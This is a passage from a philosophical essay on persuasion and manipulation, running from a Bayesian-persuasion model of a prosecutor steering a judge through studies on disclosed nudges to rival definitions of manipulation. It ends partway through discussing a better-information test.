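In their main example, a judge must convict or acquit a defendant. She values a just verdict at 1 and an unjust one at 0, so she is willing to convict if the probability of guilt is at least one half. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both start out believing that the probability of guilt is 0.3.

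The prosecutor can choose how to investigate, including whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run and what to ask an expert witness. But the law requires him to report the full result honestly, and the judge knows which investigation he chose.

If he finds out nothing, the judge always acquits, because innocence is more likely than guilt. If he runs a perfect test, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. He does best with an imperfect test that gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

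| | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty defendants | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent defendants | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| All defendants | 60 | 40 | 100 |

When the judge sees the result "guilty", she updates her belief by Bayes' rule:

P(guilty, given the result "guilty") = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

She is now indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and in the model she convicts when indifferent. The conviction rate rises from 0 to 60%, although she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty. The assumption about ties matters very little. If the test returned "guilty" for 42% of innocent defendants instead of 3/7 (about 43%), she would put the probability of guilt just above 0.5 after that result, and she would still convict more than 59% of defendants.

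To see where 3/7 comes from, let q be the share of innocent defendants for whom the test gives the result "guilty". The prosecutor has no reason to let the test clear any guilty defendants, since that would lose him convictions and make the result "guilty" less convincing. The conviction rate is therefore 0.3 + 0.7q, and he wants q to be as large as possible. But the judge convicts only if 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q) is at least 0.5, so q can be at most 3/7.

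The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's test. Without an investigation, she acquits everyone and is right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the test, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is again 70 out of 100. But instead of letting 30 guilty people go, she now convicts 30 innocent people, half of everyone she convicts. She weighs the two mistakes equally, but innocent defendants have good reason to consider a wrongful conviction worse.

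The prosecutor succeeds even though he cannot change the judge's average belief. Her belief in the defendant's guilt falls to 0 in 40% of cases and rises to 0.5 in the other 60%, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is where she started. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only limit rational updating places on him. He gains because she convicts once her belief reaches 0.5, and he loses nothing when it falls from 0.3 to 0, because she would have acquitted anyway. If the initial probability of guilt is p, with p below one half, the same method gives him a conviction rate of 2p.

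### What the model assumes

Real courts demand more than an even chance of guilt, which limits how much the prosecutor can gain from this kind of steering. If the judge convicted only when she was at least 90% sure, the prosecutor's best conviction rate would be 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33%. That is slightly above the 30% that a perfect test would give, and one convicted defendant in ten would be innocent. Robertson found that the prosecutor still benefits when the judge is extremely averse to convicting innocent people, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate her aversion.

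The prosecutor and the judge also agree on how common guilt is. Rosenthal's *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers a prosecutor who knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If earlier prosecutors won all those convictions by the method above, half of the convicted defendants were guilty and all the acquitted ones were innocent, so only 20% of all defendants were guilty. An outsider cannot tell from the conviction rate alone to what extent prosecutors have been choosing their investigations in this way.

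The prosecutor also controls what evidence exists. An unexpected witness could upset his plan, as could a defence lawyer who ordered a better test. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcome is the same even if he can withhold results, provided the judge knows which investigation he carried out and can verify what he reports. She could then treat his silence as a sign that the result was bad for his case.

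The most important assumption is that the judge knows the rule that produced the evidence and reasons about it correctly. If she took every result at face value, the prosecutor could use a test that gave the result "guilty" for everyone, and she would convict all 100 defendants and be right about only 30. Because she knows the rule and reasons correctly, his evidence leaves her, on average, no worse off than having none. Most people who read an advertisement or listen to a campaign speech know much less than she does about how the facts were chosen.

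The prosecutor has followed the simple rule, since he has given the judge true reasons and has not appealed to her emotions. Her reasoning is also faultless. The complaint against him must be that he could have found out who was innocent but chose not to. How serious that is depends on his role. A prosecutor ought to care whether the people he convicts are guilty, but a soft-drink company running a public taste test has no similar duty to look for the test its drink is most likely to fail.

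Giving people less precise information can help them. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives the example of Google reducing congestion by telling drivers only roughly how bad the traffic is. If every driver knew which road was quickest, too many might take it. So a rule requiring everybody to disclose everything would be a mistake.

### Nudges and unavoidable framing

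A speaker who has decided which facts to give must still decide how to present them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use "nudge" to mean a subtle, non-coercive influence that someone deliberately introduces to help people make better choices. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level is nudging customers towards it. An employer who enrols staff in a pension plan unless they opt out is using a default, the option that takes effect if a person does nothing.

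Framing can be a nudge, as when a doctor says that 90% of patients survive an operation rather than that 10% die. Defenders of nudging argue that this is not manipulative, because some framing is unavoidable. Even a doctor who gives both figures has to put one of them first, and a cafeteria manager has to put some food at eye level.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that although we always influence one another non-rationally, this does not excuse doing so on purpose. In its example, Jones is on his way to a job interview on a subway train so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival will be late. Jones is not excused by the fact that he could not avoid bumping people.

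The reply refutes the claim that any deliberate framing is acceptable because framing is unavoidable, but it does not show that all deliberate framing is wrong. The comparison is also imperfect, since Jones could easily have left his rival alone, while the doctor has no neutral wording available. She can still control her reason for choosing a particular wording. She might give both figures, starting with whichever her patients tend to understand better, or she might give only the survival rate because she wants the patient to agree. The second choice resembles Jones's push, although she, unlike Jones, may be trying to help.

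### Telling people about the nudge

If nudges work only on people who don't notice them, that would be a reason to regard them as manipulative. The philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 that nudges "typically work best in the dark", and researchers have since tested this by telling people about a nudge and checking whether it still works.

Several of the experiments concern advance directives, documents in which people say what treatment they would want if they became too ill to decide. In *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) gave real directives to 132 patients with incurable lung and chest diseases. Some forms had a box favouring comfort already ticked, others had a box favouring longer life already ticked, and the rest had no box ticked. Among the patients who returned a completed form, 77% chose comfort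 when it was the default, 61% when there was no default, and 43% when longer life was the default.

An investigator then telephoned the patients, explained the defaults, read their choices back to them and asked if they wanted to change anything. Only two of the 95 who had returned forms reconsidered. One changed only the person who would make decisions for him, and the other never sent in a new form. The patients may have been content with their choices, but they were also very ill, and making a change took some effort because a valid directive needed a notary or two witnesses.

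In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) reduced this problem by having everybody answer the same questions on a second form with no boxes ticked. The participants were graduates of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the *New York Times*, and the directives were hypothetical. Each participant's first form had boxes already ticked for either comfort or longer life. Some participants learned about the defaults before filling in that form, and the others learned about them afterwards, before the second form. The table gives the percentage who chose comfort, averaged across five treatments, including resuscitation and dialysis.

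| | Comfort default | Longer-life default | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, before learning of the defaults | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| First form, after learning of the defaults | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Second form, for those who learned of the defaults between the two | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

The warning reduced the difference but did not remove it. Participants also knew that other people had received the opposite default, so they had little reason to treat the ticked boxes as advice. The defaults had no effect on the more general question of whether to prioritise comfort or longer life, perhaps because most participants already had a firm view. More than 75% chose comfort in every group.

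Other experiments mostly show that disclosing a nudge does not weaken it. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications. Disclosed nudges had a slightly larger effect on people's actual choices than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). This advantage disappeared when the analysis was limited to studies that included a group with no nudge, so it is safer to conclude that disclosure made little difference. About 88% of the results concerned defaults, and only two came from field experiments.

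Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, found one clear exception among the studies of defaults with real stakes, an experiment in which disclosure reduced the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. Michaelsen also identified weaknesses in the other studies. In some, only about half of the participants or fewer could correctly answer simple questions about what the disclosure said. But in one experiment, 71% of the students noticed a default that nobody had pointed out. Many experiments therefore compared two groups that both partly understood the nudge.

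The disclosure can also be a nudge itself. In many experiments the default was to do the researchers a favour, such as answering extra questions, and one message told participants that accepting it would help the researchers achieve their objectives. This may partly explain findings such as those in *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022), where people were more likely to accept online defaults after a disclosure.

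There is therefore good evidence that defaults do not need secrecy to work, at least when the stakes are low. This does not show that they respect people's judgement, because someone who knows about a default may keep it either because she agrees with it or because she is unable to resist its influence. Halpern and colleagues suggest that many patients have no deep-seated preference about care at the end of life. If so, the default does not override what they wanted, but it is also harder to defend it in the usual way, by arguing that nudges leave people better off "as judged by themselves".

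Telling people about a nudge is also different from getting their consent to it. In *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) found that nudges work on people who have not consented to them, but lower welfare.

### Sound arguments that nobody asked for

Suppose the doctor avoids all of these faults, giving the heart patient a full and balanced account without framing anything to push him either way. He says he has decided against the operation and does not want to discuss it further, but she keeps giving him excellent reasons to have it.

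Tsai (2014) argued in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* that even rational persuasion can be disrespectful. It is paternalistic when the persuader offers reasons because they distrust the other person's ability to recognise or weigh them, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that belongs to the other person. Suppose a lawyer tells her brother that she is leaving her firm to become a painter, and the next day he sends her a spreadsheet of painters' incomes. The figures are correct, but she looked them up months ago, and by sending them he implies that she would make such a decision without thinking about money.

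Fleisje's kidney-stone patient is a harder case. His doctor kept bringing up the spinal block, but the patient had come to the hospital for medical help. Explaining it once would not have been insulting, but by the third explanation the patient could reasonably wonder whether the doctor thought he had failed to understand the first two.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, accepts that rational persuasion can wrong someone but argues that it does so by going against the person's will. The two explanations give different answers in some cases. If the lawyer asks her brother to drop the subject and he continues because he enjoys arguing with someone so clever, he does not distrust her judgement, but he is still going against her will. If she asks him to make the strongest case he can against painting, he is doing what she wants, even if he privately thinks she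 is being foolish. The reply's explanation seems better in both cases, but it has more trouble with the spreadsheet, since she had not asked him to refrain from sending it, whereas Tsai's account explains why it could still hurt her.

Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning it interferes with someone's inquiry in order to improve her knowledge or beliefs. The brother is trying to improve his sister's beliefs about painting as a career, but he leaves the decision to her, so his interference is milder than hiding her letter of resignation would be.

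Keeping quiet can be disrespectful as well. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats giving people reasons on moral questions as an essential way of recognising that they are rational. If the brother had serious doubts but said nothing because he thought his sister couldn't cope with hearing them, he would show the same distrust that Tsai objects to. The best course is probably to tell her once and stop if she asks him to.

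If he carried on, he would be influencing her too much, but it would be odd to call that manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a similar case to show that manipulation cannot simply be excessive influence.

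## Competing accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have proposed many definitions to distinguish manipulation from other unwelcome influence, such as the brother's persistent arguments. They test these definitions on cases that nearly everyone would call manipulation. In gaslighting, one person makes another doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his. In a guilt trip, one person makes another feel guiltier than she should. Nagging means repeating a demand until the other person gives in. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago uses hints and a stray handkerchief to convince Othello that his wife, Desdemona, has been unfaithful, and Othello murders her.

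A definition also has to exclude innocent influence that resembles manipulation. Barnhill tests this with pairs of cases in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*. In one case, Janice has booked a trip to Brazil. Her father wants her to save her money, but he spends the weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. In the matching case, Janice has embezzled money, her father spends the weekend telling her that this was wrong, and she feels so guilty that she returns it. He manipulates her only in the first case. Similarly, someone who bakes cookies just before showing a house to buyers is manipulating them, but a bakery that puts fresh cookies by an open window is not manipulating passers-by.

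### Hidden influence

The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation does not know or understand how someone is influencing her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave this idea its best-known form in 2019. They define manipulation as covert influence, which works in a way the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of.

The view that manipulation is hidden influence fits gaslighting, because a woman who realised what her partner was doing would have no reason to trust his word over her own memory. It also fits Iago, whom Othello takes for a friend. But guilt trips and nagging are usually obvious to the person subjected to them. As Barnhill points out, Janice may see exactly how her father is influencing her and still feel guilty and cancel the trip.

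According to Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would classify open influence of this kind as either persuasion, perhaps by bad reasons, or coercion. Neither label suits a teenager who asks for a new phone for the thirtieth time. He gave his reasons long ago, and the only penalty for refusing him is having to hear the request again, so his parent still has a reasonable alternative to giving in.

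Others have suggested that manipulators need to hide only their intentions. Radim Bělohrad argues that a manipulator always projects intentions that differ from his real ones, while Gregory Whitfield requires only that he be able to plausibly deny his real intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the nagging teenager's intention is obvious. Joel Rudinow gives an even clearer example, in which a husband who is about to leave for his weekly poker game accuses his wife of seducing him only to keep him at home, and she admits it at once. If he stays anyway, she has manipulated him without hiding anything.

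Covert influence is not always manipulation. If Janice's father secretly gave her ecstasy to make her more agreeable, Barnhill would not call it manipulation, because she thinks manipulation acts more directly on beliefs, desires or emotions. She thinks manipulators favour secrecy because it usually makes them more likely to succeed. That advantage varies, though. In the experiments on defaults, people who knew about a default were often still influenced by it.

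### Bypassing or subverting reason

One account holds that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning, whereas rational persuasion engages it. The clearest examples of such bypassing are largely imaginary. A subliminal message that made people buy a cola without thinking would bypass their reasoning completely, but real subliminal advertising almost certainly has no such power. The philosopher Eric Cave describes a related kind of influence, "motive manipulation", which works through motives the target is not conscious of. Few everyday tactics work in either way. Janice, for example, thinks about her parents' fear and cancels her trip because of it.

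*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) considers a broader view, that manipulators either bypass or subvert their target's rational capacities. These are the capacities to revise one's beliefs logically, judge options by one's own beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values in light of new information, and act on one's conclusions.

His counterexample to bypassing is a presidential candidate, Jones, who needs the votes of religious conservatives. Jones quotes Scripture at his rallies, although he is very sceptical about the Bible and the existence of God. The voters conclude that he is like them and see this as a reason to vote for him. Jones cannot be bypassing their reasoning, because his plan depends on their drawing that conclusion.

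One natural reply is that Jones subverts their reasoning, since they would be less likely to vote for him if they knew what he believed. Gorin therefore considered three things that "subverting" might mean, and offered a counterexample to each:

- **Interfering with the target's reasoning.** Officials do this when they frighten the public before introducing a security bill. But suppose a doctor wants a 90-year-old patient to turn down a treatment, and tells her that 10% of patients die instead of telling her that 90% survive. He has only exploited a bias she already had.
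- **Preventing her reasoning from serving her own aims.** The doctor does this, because the patient wants any treatment that might help her. But consider James, who will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies. Jacques believes that life would not be worth living if there were no God. James shows him the best arguments for atheism, and Jacques kills himself. His reasoning worked properly, given what he believed and valued.
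- **Preventing her reasoning from leading to what she really has reason to do.** James does this, if Jacques was wrong about what would follow from atheism. But suppose someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months' time, and gives you excellent advice and sound arguments until then so that you will trust him. Gorin thinks he is manipulating you, even though you have good reason to follow the advice.

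The last example leads to Gorin's most surprising conclusion, that you can manipulate someone using only good reasons. A critic could reply that the fault lies in the adviser's hidden purpose, not in the advice. Gorin made this reply harder by adding that the adviser has to leave the country before he can lie, so your trust in him never misleads you. People will probably disagree about whether he manipulated you for two months or was only preparing to.

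Gorin's other example of this kind is a candidate, Green, who cares only about global warming. She adopts whatever other policies are popular, argues well for them and wins. Gorin adds that these policies may be the right ones, which would give people good reason to vote for them. Once elected, she aggressively pursues plans for greenhouse gases that most of her voters oppose. If she concealed how far she would go, she misled them in a familiar way. If she was open about it, it is less clear that she manipulated anyone, since candidates often support popular policies to win.

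Massimo Renzo accepts much of this criticism in his definition of manipulation. In his view, a manipulator exploits the target's reasoning rather than bypassing it. He intentionally interferes with her efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. This definition covers Jones, who exploits the voters' efforts to choose someone who shares their values and wins their votes for someone who does not. It also covers manipulation for the target's own good. The heart patient may have good reason to have the operation, but if he has it to stop his doctor sulking, he does so for the wrong reason.

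Under Renzo's definition, whether James interferes depends on what counts as a reason. James helps Jacques follow the reasons Jacques recognises, but may lead him away from the reasons he actually has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to all accounts that define manipulation by its effect on how people respond to reasons, and says these accounts are difficult to evaluate until their defenders answer it.

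### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compared a manipulator to someone adjusting the levers of a machine. The levers are the target's beliefs, desires and emotions, and each has an ideal setting:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant to their situation.
- Desires should match what the person believes she has most reason to do.
- Emotions should fit the facts and draw attention to what matters most.

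A person acts manipulatively when they try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting. Lying is one way to do this, and Iago uses several others. His hints make Othello suspicious enough to treat the handkerchief as evidence, when he would normally have thought nothing of it. Iago keeps drawing attention to beliefs that he knows are false. He also stirs up jealousy that would be appropriate only if Desdemona had been unfaithful.

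Noggle's definition also covers some manipulation that involves no false beliefs. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat, and it is Gretel's turn. She already knows that Hansel wants Chinese food, but he sulks so that she will give his preference more weight than their agreement allows. Temptation acts on desire. When Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he could turn stones into bread, Satan is trying to make Christ want to do something he believes he should not do.

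In 1995, Claudia Mills defined manipulation more narrowly, as knowingly offering bad reasons disguised as good ones. This fits Iago's "evidence", but Barnhill objects that someone who bakes cookies to sell a house does not offer the buyers any reason. Gorin points out that James never presented atheism as a good reason to die. He used a belief that Jacques already had. Mills's definition would at least have to include exploiting a mistake that the target is already making.

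Noggle's account explains Barnhill's pairs of cases well. We can suppose Janice's father thinks she has no good reason to feel so guilty about the trip but ought to feel guilty about the embezzlement. A pleasant smell is a poor reason to buy a house but a good reason to buy a cookie.

Barnhill nevertheless thinks the account is too broad. Suppose an adviser persuades a president to invade a country by telling him it will help him win re-election. The adviser is encouraging him to be far too self-interested, but seems to be giving him information and advice, not manipulating him. Barnhill therefore adds that the target must fall short of the ideal in a way that is typically against the target's self-interest, or is likely to be in the circumstances. She says "typically" because manipulation sometimes benefits the target. In another of her examples, a nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his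 heart medicine by asking flirtatiously, "You're not going to make me beg, are you?" The medicine is good for him, but deciding in response to flirtation does not usually serve a person's interests.

### Whose standards count?

People disagree about which emotions are appropriate and which facts are relevant, so Noggle judged manipulation by the manipulator's own standards. He doubted that there is an objective standard for whether, say, anger or annoyance is appropriate. He also rejected the target's standards, because a manipulator may not know them and so could not tell whether he was manipulating her. Lying also depends on the speaker's own view, since a liar asserts what he believes to be false. On this account, honest mistakes do not count as manipulation. If a man warns his friend about a bridge that he wrongly believes to be unsafe, he gives her a false belief but does not manipulate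 her.

The disadvantage is that people with terrible standards may not count as manipulators either. Noggle accepted that a racist who stirs up racial fears may not be manipulating anyone, if he sincerely thinks those fears are appropriate. Werner changes the example to make this harder to accept. A racist school principal speaks condescendingly to a student from an oppressed group because he thinks she ought to be afraid of his own group. By Noggle's definition, he is not manipulating her, because he is moving her towards what he considers her ideal state. Werner then imagines Egon, who believes that other people's ideal state is whatever best serves Egon. He lies to people and plays on their emotions whenever it suits him, but by Noggle's definition he can never manipulate anyone, because he never leads them away from what he considers ideal for them.

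Jason Hanna and others instead use an objective standard, asking whether the influence actually makes the target's deliberation worse. Egon and the principal count as manipulators by this standard, but the standard needs a further condition to avoid counting the man who was wrong about the bridge as one too.

Another option is to keep the manipulator's standards but require him to have made some effort to see things from the target's point of view. Werner thinks Noggle's account needs a requirement like this, but cannot include one while treating the validity of the manipulator's beliefs about the target's ideal state as irrelevant. Barnhill suggests that people use the word "manipulation" inconsistently here. The two standards may also serve different purposes. The manipulator's beliefs matter when deciding whether to blame him, but an objective standard seems more useful for finding out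 what he has done to his target.

### Pressure short of coercion

Many cases of manipulation do not seem to involve a trick. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk gives the example of Mark, a horrible cook, who tells his wife Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." If he means it, her belief about what will happen is true and her alarm is appropriate.

Michael Kligman and Charles Culver proposed an account in 1992 that fits such cases better. They held that a person's influence becomes manipulative when he mainly tries to get the target's agreement by putting calculated pressure on features of her motivation that he thinks he can exploit, rather than by convincing her in good faith that an act makes sense by her own rational assessment. Coercion differs because it uses incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. The account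 fits nagging, peer pressure and the heart patient's sulking doctor well.

Manipulation does not always involve pressure. Iago manipulates Othello by tricking him, without putting any pressure on him, and gaslighting need not involve pressure either. Most philosophers who discuss manipulative pressure claim only that pressure short of coercion is enough to make an influence manipulative, not that all manipulation involves pressure.

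Barnhill also has a counterexample to that weaker claim. At a clearance sale, you and a stranger grab the same $10 coat. He glares and warns that you will regret it if you keep the coat. You doubt that he would hurt you, but he frightens you into giving it up. He pressured you, but it seems wrong to say that he manipulated you. Robert Goodin, who wrote an early book on political manipulation, described manipulation as undermining resistance, not overcoming it. Kligman and Culver could perhaps reply that manipulation requires calculated pressure, and the stranger acted on impulse. But even if he had planned the threat, he would still seem to be intimidating you rather than manipulating you.

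Rudinow defined manipulation as influencing someone by deceiving her or by playing on a supposed weakness of hers. Pressure counts only if the manipulator directs it at a weakness that he thinks will make her unable to resist. This definition covers both Iago and the wife who seduces her husband to keep him from his poker game. But it does not explain what deception and playing on a weakness have in common that makes both manipulation. Patricia Greenspan suggested that manipulation is partly coercion and partly deception. Many manipulators use both, for example by exaggerating how much a person's friends will disapprove of her. But a magician's misdirection involves no pressure, and teenagers who urge a friend to smoke need not deceive her.

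### The Mistake Account

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle proposed a way to connect pressure and trickery. He argued that manipulative pressure works only if the target acts akratically, that is, against her own judgement about what is best. For example, a parent may buy her son a new phone because she cannot bear any more nagging, while still believing that she should not.

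Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) calls the resulting theory the Mistake Account and defines manipulation as influence that works by causing a mistake. In trickery, the mistake is a faulty belief, emotion or other mental state. In manipulative pressure, it is the akratic choice, made against the person's own judgement. This account of pressure develops his earlier description of temptation as making someone's desires conflict with her view of what she has reason to do. It also distinguishes manipulative pressure from ordinary incentives, since an employee who accepts overtime because she wants the extra pay is not acting against her own judgement.

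Cohen (2025), in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, questions whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. A simple calculation shows why one might doubt this. Suppose buying the phone would lower the parent's well-being by 50 units, and putting up with the nagging would lower it by 80. Without the nagging, she should refuse. With it, she is 30 units better off buying the phone, and she may calmly decide to do so. Carola may decide just as sensibly that a bad lunch is better than letting Mark hurt himself. Neither woman acts against her own judgement, but many people would say that both have been manipulated.

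Noggle could reply that the teenager and Mark have changed their targets' options without interfering with how they decide, as Smith did when he left the clinic's admitting officer with no workable alternative. In 1996, Noggle preferred to call such cases "maneuvering", and compared the difference between maneuvering and manipulation to the difference between herding cattle and riding a horse. By 2021 he was calling them situational manipulation. Barnhill also sets such cases aside. In her example, a couple are discussing whether to go camping, and the parent who wants to go asks the children if they would like to. They cheer, and the other parent agrees to avoid disappointing them.

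This reply makes the Mistake Account consistent, but it splits nagging into two kinds. The teenager manipulates his mother in the ordinary sense if she gives in against her better judgement, whereas he only changes her situation if she decides that peace is worth giving in for. That distinction may be reasonable, but the teenager does the same thing in both cases, and he may not know or care why his mother gave in.

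In *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, De Marco and Davies announced a September 2026 issue in which Noggle and Cohen continue their argument, each setting out his view and responding to the other's. Comments from four other philosophers are to follow in March 2027.

### Carelessness and vice

Klenk argues that definitions based on trickery misdescribe what many manipulators want. A school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where children are most likely to take it wants them to eat it. He does not want them to choose it for a bad reason, though he does not mind if they do. Klenk also imagines a politician who cares nothing about the environment but wins an election by giving good arguments for protecting it. She is not trying to give voters false beliefs.

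Klenk thinks manipulators are careless in how they influence others. They choose a method because it works, not because it will help the target see what reasons she has. He compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called "bullshit", speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. On this account, people who sulk or apply pressure may manipulate others without planning to.

Klenk turns this into a test with two conditions, and says that someone who fails to meet either of them is acting manipulatively:

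1. If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the person would have chosen a different one.
2. The method does reveal reasons to the target.

The politician fails the first condition because she would have used empty slogans if they had worked better. The test therefore explains how someone can manipulate people with good arguments, which was the hardest part of Gorin's challenge.

Taken literally, however, the second condition implies that a teacher manipulates his class if he sincerely tries to explain something but only confuses them. The version of Klenk's view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this, because its test is only whether the influencer cares if his method reveals reasons.

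Threats are a more serious difficulty for the test. Mark's threat gives Carola a reason to eat her lunch. If giving someone a new reason counts as revealing one, Mark seems to meet both conditions, because he would have tried something else if the threat had given her no reason to eat. If it does not count, Mark fails the test, but so does a robber with a gun, and coercion becomes a form of manipulation. Klenk tries to separate coercion from manipulation by saying that a coercer depends on giving his victim a good reason to comply, but Mark depends on this too.

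The account also applies to much ordinary behaviour. Someone who asks for a date in a charming way is probably not trying to reveal reasons. Barnhill denies that this has to be manipulation, whereas Klenk accepts that lovers often manipulate each other and thinks they may do so legitimately. People who use "manipulation" as a criticism will find his definition too broad.

Marcia Baron also focused on the manipulator, but treated manipulativeness as a vice in Aristotle's sense. Aristotle held that a virtue usually lies between two opposite faults. A host who lets a drunk guest drive home does too little to influence him. A manipulative person errs in the other direction, by influencing people too readily, in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. This suggests why we might group trickery with pressure, since the same overbearing person may well use both. But coercion and the brother's unwanted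 arguments are also excessive influence, so we cannot tell from the vice alone which acts are manipulative.

### Doing without a strict definition

After so many counterexamples, some philosophers have concluded that no strict definition is possible. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". Many features help to make an influence manipulative, including deceptiveness, subtlety, pressure, ulterior motives and playing on non-rational impulses. None is sufficient, perhaps none is necessary, and no rule determines which combinations are enough. Barnhill found this view tempting, and joked that she would say Ackerman had been right if her audience thought of seventeen counterexamples to her own definition.

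Cohen reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In the chapter *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, he argues that rational persuasion and other kinds of influence are so closely interwoven that we cannot define manipulation by contrasting them. Even a good argument comes in some tone of voice. He thinks that we call an influence manipulation when it seems apt to describe it as operating a person like a machine, which he calls "mechanification". The description is more apt the more the influence has features such as these:

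- the influencer intends to treat the target in this way
- he gets "into the target's head"
- he exploits her psychological vulnerabilities
- she cannot easily see what he is doing
- it affects her in ways she does not want
- it differs from what people would expect in that situation

Each influence therefore falls somewhere on a scale, with no sharp boundary between manipulation and other kinds of influence. Gaslighting would be near the manipulative end, since it has most of these features. A teenager's nagging has fewer of them, because his parent can see what he is doing and probably expected it. This approach explains why people agree that Iago is manipulative but disagree about nudges. However, it is hard to test, since Cohen can treat almost any counterexample as a borderline case. He also counts many harmless social skills as manipulation, such as soothing someone's insecurities to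 make a conversation go more smoothly.

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, point out that a concept can be useful without a strict definition. Nobody can say exactly how high a hill must be to count as a mountain, but geologists still study mountains. They also note that if no feature is common to all manipulation, there may be no single moral reason against all of it. They add that philosophers have mostly tested definitions against their own intuitions, which people in other times and places may not share.

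For some purposes an approximate definition is enough. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Defining Manipulation* (2025), says there is no single definition, but suggests understanding manipulation as influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This covers trickery and covert influence, but it is less helpful in disputed cases, because people who disagree about whether a default or a flirtatious nurse is manipulative will probably also disagree about whether it is disrespectful. Sunstein wants a definition mainly to support a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, and such a right needs to cover only the forms that governments should regulate.

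### Five cases compared

The table shows how the main definitions classify five cases. The subliminal advert is assumed to work as people imagine, and the person using the guilt trip is assumed to think the guilt is excessive. The slanted adviser says only true things but knowingly leaves out important facts, and the listener trusts him to be balanced. Cohen's account is left out because its answers are matters of degree rather than yes or no.

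| Case | Covert influence | Bypassing or subverting reason | Trickery | Pressure | Mistake Account | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal advert | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the viewer sees no reason to want the product | No | Yes, if the viewer sees no reason to want the product | Yes |
| Guilt trip | No, if it is open | Yes, by subverting it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gaslighting | Yes | Yes, by subverting it | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes |
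| Nagging | No | Only if the target gives in against her own judgement | Doubtful | Yes | Only if the target gives in against her own judgement | Yes, if any method that worked would do |
| True but slanted advice | Yes | Disputed, since the listener may reason well from the facts she has | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

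## Would the person choose the same with better information?

The definitions compared so far all concern how an influence works. Another approach is to ask whether the target would still make the same choice if better informed. Suppose the heart patient agrees to surgery because his doctor tells him that nobody has ever died of it. If he would refuse on learning that 8% of patients die, it is natural to conclude that the doctor's lie undermined his decision.

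### The argument

We can set out the reasoning behind this better-information test as follows:

1. An influence undermines a person's decision if it leads her to make a choice that does not reflect her own values and judgement.
2. A choice does not reflect her own values and judgement if she would reject it when better informed.
3. This influence led her to make a choice that she would reject when better informed.
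4. Therefore, this influence undermined her decision.

The influence has to affect the decision. If the patient had already decided on the operation without asking about the risks, and the lie had no effect on him, premise 3 is false. But most of the disagreement is about premise 2.

To write the test formally, let c(O, K) be the option a person chooses when her options are O and her information is K. Suppose an influence leaves her with options O and information K, and let K* be better information. Her choice fails the test if

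c(O, K) ≠ c(O, K*).

The test changes only what the person knows, so the options, O, are the same on both sides. The patient can choose surgery or pills. He chooses surgery when his information, K, includes the doctor's lie, but he chooses pills when the better information, K*, gives him the true death rate.

### Better informed about what?

"Better information" can mean several things:

- the relevant facts about the options, such as the death rate
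- the influencer's aim and method, such as the fact that the doctor gave only the survival rate because more patients then agree
- everything that an idealised version of the target would know, including what it would be like to live with each outcome

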